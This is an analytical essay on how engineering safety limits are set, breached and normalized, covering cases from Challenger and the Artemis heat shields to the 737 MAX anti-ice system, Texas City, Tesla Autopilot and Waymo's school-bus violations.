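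Hot gas was not supposed to touch the O-rings, but engineers found that it had eroded one on the Shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and they found more damage on later flights. Managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, accepted the erosion, reasoning that it was limited and that a second ring backed up the first. In April 1985, hot gas burned through the first ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the second. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, but its managers waived it for every flight up to Challenger's last.

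Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, disputed the claim that the shuttle's O-rings had a safety margin. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that a safety factor applies to loads a structure can bear without damage. If a bridge cracks a third of the way through under a load it was meant to carry, it has no safety factor, because the designers did not expect or understand the crack.

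Temperature was one of the things they did not understand. Cold rubber is stiffer and fills a gap more slowly. The flight with the coldest joint so far, at 53°F, had shown some of the worst leakage past a ring. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to fly below 53°F. NASA's managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. The Commission estimated that the joint was at about 28°F at launch.

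No launch commit criterion covered the temperature of the joint. The closest was a range of 40 to 90°F for the average temperature of the propellant, which changes slowly in such a large motor and is a poor guide to the temperature of a ring near the surface on a freezing morning. The engineers were trying to set a limit overnight, with incomplete data, when they should have had one years earlier. The boundary premise had therefore never been established for cold weather, and the boundary for erosion kept widening to include whatever had happened on the last flight.

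### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave this kind of drift its usual name, the *normalization of deviance*, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers would notice damage that the design did not allow for, treat it as a possible danger, study it, and conclude that the risk was acceptable. After that, they expected similar damage, and only worse damage would alarm them again. Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly risking the crew's lives to stay on schedule, as many people had assumed. Waiving the launch constraint was itself an official procedure.

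She also described the pressures that made each step seem reasonable. Everyone worked knowing that the Shuttle was supposed to fly often. Information about the joints passed up through layers of review, and reviewers at each layer saw a shorter and more confident version of the evidence.

The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that this explanation substitutes culture for power. The final teleconference supports him. Thiokol's engineers had not come to regard the cold as normal, and they argued against launching. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe. Their managers overruled them after a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Training everyone to notice drift won't solve the problem if managers have the authority to ignore the people who see the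 danger.

Vaughan's account still helps explain why Thiokol's engineers struggled to justify calling the same joint unacceptable, because the company had recommended flying after each earlier discovery of erosion. Her theory seems stronger for 1981 to 1985 than for the night before the launch, when the disagreement was in the open.

The theory is also difficult to apply before an accident. Engineers often revise their expectations when they learn more, and most of these revisions are probably harmless. Relaxing the rule behind NASA's smudge waiver, for example, would have been sensible. The deviant revision is easy to identify after an accident, but a failed prediction is a more useful sign. If engineers state how much damage they expect and a later flight exceeds it, they have evidence that they don't understand the cause, and raising the limit to fit the new result ignores that evidence.

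### What accident reports can and cannot show

An investigation can establish with great confidence how a failure happened. The Ariane inquiry recovered both inertial units, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation with the rocket's actual trajectory. GAO's staff examined the Patriot's machine instructions and checked the Army's calculations. One case this well documented is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. It can also show which safeguard people were actually relying on, such as a pilot's reaction time.

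Investigators are less reliable when they describe what people should have noticed. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known historical conflict and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to think its ending was the one to expect, even when asked to judge as if they didn't know it. Investigators always know the ending too, so once the rocket has exploded, a missing line about trajectory stands out from thousands of pages of documents in a way that it could not have before. Lions partly acknowledged this, noting that the reviews had dealt successfully with thousands of problems and that errors of this type are hard to detect.

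The larger problem is selection bias, because inquiries examine only the justifications that failed. Suppose engineers make 1,000 envelope arguments, 700 of them rest on assumptions nobody has rechecked since the system changed, and ten of those 700 end in accidents. Every accident report will describe an outdated assumption, so a reader may conclude that outdated assumptions usually lead to accidents, although only about 1.4% of them did. If just 20 of the 1,000 arguments had been out of date and the same ten had failed, the rate would be 50%, but the ten reports would be the same.

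The reports also incidentally record a few cases where the justification held. Ariane's engineers used the same kind of reasoning for three variables, and the inquiry found it faulty for one. Ariane 4 had flown with the unprotected conversion and never had this failure. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same bad sensor, switched off the stabiliser's motor as Boeing had assumed pilots would, and landed safely. That crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit, who pointed out that the aircraft was diving. Three known cases, each with a different crew, are far too few to give a success rate, but the safe landing at least shows that Boeing's assumption was not absurd.

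The Challenger data show that leaving out uneventful flights can hide a pattern. The Rogers Commission first plotted only the flights with damaged O-rings, and the damage seemed to be spread over the whole range of temperatures. The link between cold and damage became plain when it added the flights without damage. Only three of about twenty flights with joints at 66°F or warmer had shown damage, while all four of the colder ones had.

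## Recent decisions followed to their outcome

Two recent decisions avoid part of the hindsight problem because people made their objections and predictions public before the outcomes were known. NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon behind a type of heat shield that had shed chunks on its previous flight. The FAA let airlines keep flying Boeing 737 MAX jets whose engine inlets could overheat, and Boeing asked to bring out a new model with the same flaw. Both cases became well known through controversy, so they are not a fair sample of envelope arguments.

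### What went wrong on Artemis I

Orion is NASA's capsule for carrying astronauts to the Moon and back. On its return it relies on a heat shield 16.5 feet across, which has no backup. The shield is covered in blocks of Avcoat, a material whose surface chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. After the uncrewed Artemis I test flight ended in December 2022, engineers found that charred material had broken off in more than 100 places.

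NASA published its diagnosis two years later. Artemis I had used a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere to slow down, rises, and then descends for good. This extends its range, which gives more choice over where it lands. The heating eased between the dips, which slowed the formation of the porous char that normally lets gas escape. But the shield was still hot enough to produce gas inside the Avcoat. Most of the Avcoat wasn't permeable, so pressure built up until the material cracked.

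The main clue was that a few patches of the shield happened to be permeable, and none of them cracked. Engineers then reproduced the cracking in an arc jet, a test chamber that blasts samples with very hot gas, and compared permeable and impermeable Avcoat in the same block. They ran 121 tests in all.

NASA had also simulated the skip before Artemis I, but at much higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. In those tests the char formed quickly and the gas escaped. Unlike a wing, Avcoat could pass the severe test and still crack in milder conditions, so the engineers missed the failure despite testing beyond flight conditions.

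### A shorter way home

Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, explained in The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* that NASA could either make the heat shield from better material or give it an easier return. Changing the material meant replacing the shield NASA had already built for Artemis II, which might have delayed the mission by a year or more. Krishna (2026) reports in *Artemis II's last test* that this shield was even less permeable than the one on Artemis I. NASA had made it that way so that engineers could more easily test its bond to the capsule.

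NASA kept the shield and changed the return. It limited Orion to 1,775 nautical miles between entering the atmosphere and the end of the heating, so that the Avcoat would spend less time at the temperatures that had caused the damage. The limit ruled out about half of each launch window. It also left the capsule less room to steer away from bad weather near the landing site, Fortune (2026) noted. (Officials described the new path as a shorter skip, while a later technical paper, cited in OKDiario's *Del 103 al 9* (2026), described it as having no skip at all.)

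Reid Wiseman, the mission's commander, gave the operational-envelope justification in July 2025, when he told reporters that the shield would be safe to fly if NASA stuck to the new path, according to KEYT. The failure was triggered by gas building up in impermeable Avcoat during a long spell of moderate heating, and the 1,775-mile limit set the boundary of the envelope. The argument had to hold for only one flight, so it hardly mattered whether the envelope would last beyond it.

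### The case against flying

Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher who flew on the first Shuttle mission after the loss of Columbia, thought NASA didn't understand the trigger. NASA invited him to a meeting at its headquarters on 8 January 2026 and gave him one day beforehand to read some of the documents. Before the launch, he set out his objections in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026).

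His main complaint was that NASA had no way to predict spallation, the breaking away of whole chunks. Its engineers relied on the Crack Indicator Tool, which they had calibrated on flat samples four to six inches wide. The tool estimated whether a crack might start, but did not model how the crack would grow or how a curved shield 16.5 feet across would behave under heat, air pressure and vibration together. Avcoat's permeability can also vary by a factor of 1,000 or more within one block, which makes the gas pressure very hard to calculate.

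NASA's team called its results conservative, and Camarda replied that nobody could know this. Engineers often run a model thousands of times with slightly different inputs to see how bad the outcome could get. If the model leaves out the process that causes the damage, they can't tell from those runs how wrong the model is. Camarda saw the same mistake in the Challenger engineers' use of a simplified model of O-ring erosion.

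Camarda also had a more specific objection about timing. He said a chart in an internal NASA report showed that 40–45% of the medium and large chunks came off Artemis I during the first 240 seconds of heating, before the lull that NASA blamed for most of the damage. He argued that shortening the lull would therefore "do little", especially with a less permeable shield. This challenged the word "only" in the trigger premise. But nobody at the meeting had shown Camarda the new trajectory, so he was poorly placed to judge how it would change the first few minutes.

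NASA could answer that it had reproduced the cracking on the ground and that an independent review team had agreed with the diagnosis. Camarda did not consider the reviewers independent. He said the team had heard little dissent and that its leader had insisted on a unanimous report.

NASA's engineers also calculated that even if an entire block of Avcoat came off, the carbon-fibre structure behind it would survive and the crew would get home. This argument, which did not depend on predicting spallation, persuaded John "Danny" Olivas, another former astronaut who reviewed the evidence. Olivas told Krishna that Camarda was "100 percent accurate" in saying that NASA lacked a complete picture of the physics, but he thought the worst case was survivable. At the end of the meeting, NASA presented a torch test of the structure, which Camarda dismissed as a sign of desperation.

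Camarda seems to dismiss the worst-case analysis too quickly. A mistake about how gas moves through Avcoat would not necessarily invalidate a calculation about the structure behind it, so the analysis gave NASA some protection against being wrong about the cause. However, it covered damage that no Orion capsule had suffered in flight.

In an interview for Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, heat-shield engineer Ed Pope estimated the chance of a shield failure at between one in 50 and one in five. He expected the mission to succeed, but objected that NASA had neither changed the shield's material nor tested the new reentry path without a crew.

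### Nine spots against 103

Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. In October NASA reported that engineers had found nine spots of char loss on the heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

The safe landing is weak evidence about the shield. Pope's figures put the crew's chance of surviving the heat of re-entry at 80% to 98%, so even someone who agreed with him would have expected them to return.

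The count of damaged spots is much better evidence, because the two sides had expected different results. Suppose the new path had prevented every later loss on Artemis I but none of the early ones. If small pieces came off at the same times as large ones, 41 to 46 of the 103 spots (40–45%) would have remained. Engineers found nine. Camarda was apparently wrong that the change would do little. He had also expected this shield to do worse than the last one because of its permeability, which makes the result more impressive.

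NASA says the result proves that the new trajectory worked. The trajectory is the most likely explanation, but one flight on each path falls a little short of proof. The two shields weren't identical, and nobody has flown the same path twice to see how much the count varies by chance. Each shield has 186 blocks, so it gives more information than a single yes-or-no result, but the blocks aren't independent tests because all of those on a capsule go through the same entry.

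The result also leaves Camarda's complaint about prediction partly unanswered. Howard Hu, Orion's programme manager, said before the landing that char loss would be "not zero", but smaller than on Artemis I. He was right, but he gave no number, so 30 spots would also have fitted his forecast. NASA says the shield's performance matched its calculations and ground tests. Engineers would need to compare the predicted and actual size and position of each spot to show that they can predict spallation itself.

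The count stayed above zero because the new path reduced the shield's exposure without removing the cause. Most of the Avcoat still couldn't vent, and it still spent some time at the damaging temperatures. Damage becomes less common as the path gets shorter, so engineers had to choose how much to tolerate when they set the 1,775-mile limit. The 787's timer, by contrast, causes no failure until it overflows after 248 days. Some of the nine spots may have another cause. Engineers began X-raying the shield and cutting samples from it in August, and were still taking samples when NASA announced the count.

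Before Artemis II flew, NASA had already decided to change the heat shields on later missions, so the nine spots did not prompt the change. More permeable Avcoat lets the gas escape on any reentry path, which addresses the failure mode itself, and it should also restore some of the launch dates that mission planners lost. Technicians attached a shield with the improved material to the Artemis III capsule in July 2026.

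The new material will need its own evidence, because the Artemis II flight data comes from the old Avcoat and will be of limited use. Artemis III will stay in low Earth orbit, so its capsule will return more slowly than one coming from the Moon. NASA plans its next lunar mission, Artemis IV, for 2028, and that capsule will probably be carrying a crew when the new shield makes its first return at lunar speed.

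### The 737 MAX's overheating inlets

An airliner's engine anti-ice system heats the inlet, the ring at the front of the engine housing, to prevent ice from building up. Boeing makes the 737 MAX's inlets from carbon composite instead of metal. In June 2023 the FAA learned that flight tests and analysis had shown the system could overheat the inlet's inner wall until it failed. This could happen if the system ran for more than five minutes in dry air at certain combinations of altitude, temperature and engine speed. The inlet could then break off and hit the wing or tail, or smash a window. The FAA warned that pilots could lose control of the aircraft, although it had no reports of an inlet failing this way in service.

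The FAA's directive of August 2023 let the existing fleet, including 402 aircraft on the US register, keep flying under a crew procedure. Associated Press' *Boeing seeks FAA exemption from safety standard on troubled 737 Max planes* (2024) describes this as a five-minute limit on using the system in dry conditions. The wording the FAA added to the flight manual is stricter and bars pilots from using the system in flight unless they are in icing conditions or expect them. A pilot who forgets to turn the system off has five minutes before damage becomes possible, whereas the corresponding margin on the 787 was 128 days.

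The FAA also checked whether any earlier permission conflicted with the new rule, and found one that did. Airlines' minimum equipment lists allowed a MAX to take off with an anti-ice valve locked open, so the pilots could not have followed the procedure on that engine. The FAA banned such departures until someone had analysed whether continuous heating would make the inlet fail. A similar check could have caught the two conflicting waivers in the rocket example.

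The MAX 7, a smaller model, was not yet in service. Boeing asked the FAA to exempt it from several design rules until 31 May 2026, so that airlines could fly it under the same crew procedure while the company developed a permanent fix (FAA, *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company*, 2023). The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wants FAA to exempt Max 7 from safety rules* quotes Boeing as calling a breakup of the engine housing "extremely improbable". Boeing pointed out that MAX aircraft had flown more than 6.5 million hours since 2017 with no reported case of parts coming off because of overheating.

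That is a better argument than it may look. Pilots flew most of those hours before anyone had warned them about the inlet, so a fleet that follows the new procedure ought to be safer still. But the record can't support such a strong claim alone. By the rule of three, it gives an upper limit of:

3 ÷ 6,500,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10^-7 failures per hour

This is about one failure in 2.2 million hours, while the usual standard for a catastrophic failure on an airliner is one in a billion hours. Boeing would have needed a record about 460 times as long, or some other evidence, such as measurements showing that the dangerous conditions rarely coincide.

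Flight hours are also a poor measure of exposure, because an hour with the anti-ice system off doesn't test whether the inlet can withstand the heat. The relevant number is how often crews had left the system on in dry air for more than five minutes, at the altitudes and engine speeds that matter. An inlet can be damaged without falling off, and Boeing was still inspecting aircraft in service for damage when the petition became news in January 2024.

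Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for American Airlines' pilots, said they were not interested in exemptions "that depend on human memory". They had good reason to be wary, since Boeing had also relied on pilots' reactions when it assessed MCAS. On 24 January Senator Tammy Duckworth wrote to the head of the FAA to oppose the exemption and warned of debris that could pierce the fuselage (Duckworth, 2024).

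Boeing withdrew its request later that month (The Air Current, *Boeing withdraws exemption request for 737 Max 7 inlet de-icing system*), so the FAA never had to rule on whether the risk was acceptable. A different MAX had lost part of its fuselage in flight a few weeks earlier, and the withdrawal may reflect the pressure on Boeing more than the quality of its argument.

On 3 August 2026 the FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 with a redesigned anti-ice system that prevents the inlet from overheating. Boeing's exemption would have expired two months earlier. The delay had other causes, including changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts, and the anti-ice redesign may have been ready sooner.

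For more than two years, the same procedure was acceptable on the MAX 8 and 9 but not on the MAX 7. The danger on any one flight was presumably similar, but rejecting the procedure would have grounded the existing aircraft and only delayed the MAX 7, a new model. Regulators and the public often tolerate a weak safeguard on equipment already in use that they wouldn't accept on something new.

### How each limit was kept

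| Case | What has to be avoided | What prevents it | How often it has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis II | A long spell of moderate heating | A planned entry path, and launch dates that allow it | Once |
| Later Orion shields | Gas trapped in the Avcoat | More permeable material | On every return |
| MAX 8 and 9 under the 2023 directive | Anti-ice heating in dry air | Pilots who switch the system off | Whenever they have used it |
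| MAX 7 as certified | An overheated inlet | A redesigned anti-ice system | Whenever the system is on |

NASA could plan the Artemis II entry months ahead, choose a launch date that allowed it, and measure afterwards how closely Orion had followed the plan. The capsule entered the atmosphere within 192 feet of its target and landed 0.59 miles from the predicted spot. There is good evidence that Orion stayed within the planned entry envelope, whatever remains uncertain about its Avcoat heat shield.

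The MAX procedure sits near the bottom of the usual ranking of safeguards, and pilots have to follow it again and again. Suppose that the 402 US aircraft each fly four times a day, that crews use the anti-ice system on a tenth of those flights, and that they forget to switch it off once in every 1,000 uses:

402 × 4 × 365 × 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 59 lapses a year

Most of these lapses would probably be harmless, because the crew might notice within five minutes or the aircraft might be at a safe altitude and engine speed. The rates are invented, but they show why a procedure that is unlikely to fail on any one flight can still fail regularly across a fleet. Neither the FAA's directive nor the quoted parts of Boeing's petition estimate how often crews forget. Without that figure, no one can tell from a lack of accidents whether pilots reliably switch the system off or the inlets are tougher than the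 tests suggested.

NASA faced a harder problem with Boeing's Starliner capsule because it couldn't tell which conditions to avoid. In June 2024, several thrusters failed as Starliner carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight, and the capsule lost manoeuvrability during the approach. NASA and Boeing spent the summer firing the thrusters in orbit and testing others on the ground. In September NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule, according to Aerospace America. Investigators later found that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews had at times overridden technical concerns. Eighteen months after the capsule landed, NASA said the technical root cause was still being investigated.

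## How often real operation leaves its limits, and how people judge it

Boeing's argument about the 737 MAX's anti-ice system lacked an important number, how often crews forget to switch the system off. People have counted breaches of some other limits and found them far more common than accidents.

### Approaches that pilots should abandon

Rules vary between airlines, but an airliner on final approach must typically be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport, or by 500 feet in clear weather. This means it is lined up with the runway and on the right descent path, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. It should be no more than about 20 knots above its reference landing speed and sinking no faster than 1,000 feet a minute. If the approach isn't stable, the pilots must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. This is a written procedure, and nothing in the aircraft prevents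 them from landing anyway.

About 96% of approaches are stable, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), an announcement from a non-profit group that studies aviation safety. Pilots abandon only about 3% of the others. In a million approaches, that gives:

Unstable: 1,000,000 × 0.04 = 40,000

Abandoned: 40,000 × 0.03 = 1,200

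Continued: 40,000 − 1,200 = 38,800

Crews stay within the limits most of the time, but when they don't, the safety rule meant for those cases works only about 3% of the time.

Continuing does appear to be dangerous. ICAO's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a set of slides on the Foundation's study, puts 48% of runway excursions (aircraft running off the end or side of a runway) after unstable approaches and 52% after stable ones. Combined with the counts above, this gives a relative risk of:

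(0.48 ÷ 38,800) ÷ (0.52 ÷ 960,000) ≈ 23

A continued unstable approach is about 23 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. The ratio is rough because the figures come from different samples, and pilots may be more willing to continue when the approach is only slightly outside the limits.

Individual pilots will hardly ever see that difference. If one landing in a million ends in a runway excursion, continuing an unstable approach would lead to one about once in 80,000 times. A pilot with an average record who flies 10,000 approaches in a career would continue about 390 unstable ones and have a 99.5% chance of never running off the runway after one.

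The 52% of excursions that follow stable approaches are a problem for the boundary premise. Aviation Week's *Checklist* explains that these flights became unstable only during the landing, so the crews had met every criterion at 500 or 1,000 feet.

The stated limits don't always match the real danger. Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Envelopes and Operational Limits Assumptions* (2022) gives the example of an approach that is much too fast, but to a very long, dry runway with a strong headwind, which breaks the rule and may still end safely. An approach to a short, wet runway with a tailwind can satisfy the rule and carry more risk than the airline would accept. Pilots know that the criteria are a crude guide, which probably helps explain why so many continue approaches that break them, but they have to decide whether to continue at one of the busiest moments of the flight.

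Aviation Week also repeats the Foundation's estimate that going around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions and 54% of all accidents. The second figure seems to come from applying the result for excursions to every kind of approach and landing accident. These make up about 65% of all accidents, according to the slides, and 83% of 65% is 54%. Going around also has risks, including loss of control during the climb, which would have offset some of the benefit of perfect compliance.

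### The Texas City tower

Pilots break the stability limits on one approach in 25. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, operators broke the limits on one distillation tower more often than they stayed within them.

On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting the 170-foot tower after maintenance. The procedure called for a few feet of liquid at the bottom, but the operators pumped liquid in for hours with the outlet closed, until it was about 158 feet deep. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower, and it wrongly showed the level falling. A separate high-level alarm failed. Liquid overflowed, sprayed out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded and killed 15 people.

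The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, reviewed the tower's records. In preliminary findings from October 2005, it reported that pressures and liquid levels had been abnormally high in most of 17 start-ups since April 2000. The pressure-relief valves had probably opened several times. BP had not investigated these start-ups as near misses or used them to reconsider the tower's design and instruments.

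The operators overfilled the tower to protect the furnace that heated the liquid. The CSB's 2007 final report explains that the level tended to swing during a start-up, and if it fell too far, the furnace could lose its flow and be damaged. The operators' practical experience conflicted with the written limit, and for years their way seemed to work.

Seventeen start-ups without an explosion were weak evidence of safety. By the calculation behind the rule of three, they can rule out only an explosion risk above about 16% per start-up. The gauge also covered so little of the tower that its records could show that the liquid had gone too high, but not how close the tower had come to overflowing.

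The CSB's figure is unusually useful because it counts all the start-ups in a period, including the uneventful ones. Most accident reports describe only a few earlier warnings. The CSB also identified at least eight releases of flammable vapour from the unit's vent stack between 1994 and 2004, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how often the stack was in use.

### Autopilot and its intended roads

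Car makers can use software to enforce some limits that refineries and airlines leave to people. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, confines its driverless cars to areas it has mapped. Passengers can't order rides outside those areas, so Waymo enforces at least the location limits of its operational design domain (ODD).

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. For years the owner's manual said the steering function was meant for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on almost anywhere the car could detect lane markings.

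In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The highway had junctions, so it was outside the conditions Tesla had described. In September 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards to restrict their automated systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, but in February 2020 the NTSB's chairman complained publicly that Tesla still had not.

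By then, another driver had died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. During that investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

Tesla's reply is, in effect, that containment is the driver's job. This is partly convincing, because an attentive driver can brake for a lorry that the car has missed, whereas a driverless taxi has no driver to do so. But the driver then has to know the system's limits and stay alert while it does most of the driving. In both Florida crashes, the NTSB found that the Tesla driver had relied too much on the automation and was not paying attention, although it also blamed the lorry drivers for failing to give way.

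In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, though it disagreed with the analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator. The new software added warnings and checks, including some for drivers who used the steering function away from controlled-access highways, but it did not bar them from using it there. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were enough.

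Nobody outside Tesla could calculate how much this gap mattered. For years, Tesla's published Autopilot crash rates did not separate the intended roads from other roads. NHTSA also found that Tesla's cars mostly reported a crash automatically only if an airbag or another explosive restraint went off. Airbags go off in about 18% of crashes reported to the police, so a count based on these automatic reports misses most of the rest.

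### Waymo and stopped school buses

A robotaxi that stays on mapped streets can still encounter difficult situations. A school bus can stop on any of those streets, and drivers in the United States must generally stop for one while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out.

In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an older feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and a new method for predicting what other road users were about to do. Waymo released the new method on 20 August and deployed it widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting behind a stop arm as blocking the bus, and move the car. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, but its safety depended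 on the prediction method, so the persistence premise failed when engineers changed that method.

NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025, after video showed a Waymo in Atlanta driving around the front of a stopped bus while children were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA wrote that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had probably happened before.

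Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a fix on its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November a lawyer for the Austin school district in Texas sent the company a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reporting 19 occasions since the start of the school year when a Waymo had illegally passed one of the district's buses, or about 1.5 a week. In one case a pupil was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

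This was a request for a narrower ODD. Its main advantage over a repair was that it would have kept the cars away from most school buses whatever was causing the violations. It would also have been easy to enforce, because a computer can check the time. But it would have taken the cars out of service for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours.

A district spokesperson said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company said its cars had not hit anyone in these incidents and were already safer around school buses than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo made the same comparison when it announced a recall in early December. Waymo had finished updating all 3,067 recalled vehicles by 17 November, so the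 recall led to no further changes on the road.

### Later violations and other causes

Five of Austin's 19 violations took place after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and gives a total of 24.

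Waymo had tried to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses. In early December it brought two cars to a school district parking lot and spent four hours testing them with seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed.

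The incident on 12 January had a different cause from the one in the recall, and correcting the software's predictions could not have prevented it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, says that the car stopped correctly and sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars from a distance. The question was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

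There may also have been other causes before August. Waymo dates the first known event of the kind described in its recall to 22 September, but the Austin district's videos go back to the first week of classes in August (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*), and Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Either Waymo missed some early examples or the cars were also passing buses for another reason. The January incident by itself shows that the known cause wasn't the only one, so the trigger premise failed too.

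### Better or worse than human drivers?

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is hard to check. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers of all kinds when Waymo had received 24, or about 0.34% of them. That is a good record only if Waymo accounted for more than 0.34% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and the published figures don't include that share. In the 12 January incident, five other vehicles also passed the bus.

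Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, thought human drivers compared well with Waymo's cars. About 98% of drivers ticketed in the first semester did not receive a second ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). The comparison is partly unfair because a typical driver may have few chances to pass a stopped school bus twice in a semester. Waymo's cars share software and drive all day, so counting the fleet as one driver almost guarantees repeat offences. Pickford still had a point about learning, because an update should correct every car at once.

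Mileage is not much help either, because the miles come from every city Waymo served and most were driven with no school bus in sight. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 26 million miles in the roughly 13 weeks covered by the district's letter, or one Austin violation per 1.4 million miles. The useful denominator is the number of times a car met a stopped bus, but Waymo says only that its cars safely handle "thousands" of encounters a week nationwide. If that meant 3,000, Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be one in every 2,000, and the true rate would be higher because Austin is only one city.

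The district's count allows a rough check on whether the November update helped. It recorded another five violations in the eight weeks after its letter. If three of those weeks were holidays, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average in the five school weeks, with about a 24% chance of five or fewer. Waymo's claim of "material improvement" may well be right, but this count is too small to confirm it.

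### Where the inquiries stand

NHTSA closed its first inquiry in November 2026 and opened a second, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. NHTSA will also investigate what caused those incidents.

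Most incidents came after the update, but the weekly rate could still have fallen by half, because there were about 30 school weeks after the update and only 13 before it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If the incidents also stopped then, most of them would have fallen within a single winter. That would suggest that the November update did little and that later changes solved the problem.

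Nobody outside the inquiry can tell which account is right. NHTSA treats the total count as confidential in its filing, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Citations also miss some incidents. They depend on a camera or a police officer, they largely stop when schools close for the summer, and the event that Waymo dates to 22 September never led to one. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so its count is probably much more complete than the count in a district without cameras.

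The NTSB opened a separate investigation in January 2026, which it expected to take 12 to 14 months.

Waymo has since shown that it can withdraw from part of its ODD quickly. In November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after several drove into an active construction zone, and the company suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them, as the Bulgarian newspaper Сега describes in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). California's regulator had the authority to order a restriction, unlike the Austin school district, which could only ask for one.

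### Why harmless breaches are reassuring

People can take a breach that ends well as a warning or as proof that the limit was too strict. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, management researchers at Georgetown University, have run experiments to find out which they choose. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants including students, NASA staff and contractors read about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager always made the same decisions under time pressure, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into a problem and escaped disaster by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

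In another experiment, participants driving an imaginary Mars rover learned that there was a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm and that a storm had a 40% chance of destroying the wheels. Driving on therefore carried a 38% chance of losing the rover. Half also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), report that about 75% of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

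A difference of 62 percentage points is very large, but some of it could be reasonable. Suppose a participant thought the true figure was equally likely to be 5% or the official 40%. The chance of surviving three storms is 0.6³, or about 22%, if the official figure is right, and 0.95³, or about 86%, if the lower one is. After three safe storms, the participant should be about 80% confident in the lower figure.

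Dillon and Tinsley argue that this was not the main reason, and that people accepted the stated odds but felt less endangered by them. No real rover or crew was at stake in the experiments, so the size of the effect may be different in a control room.

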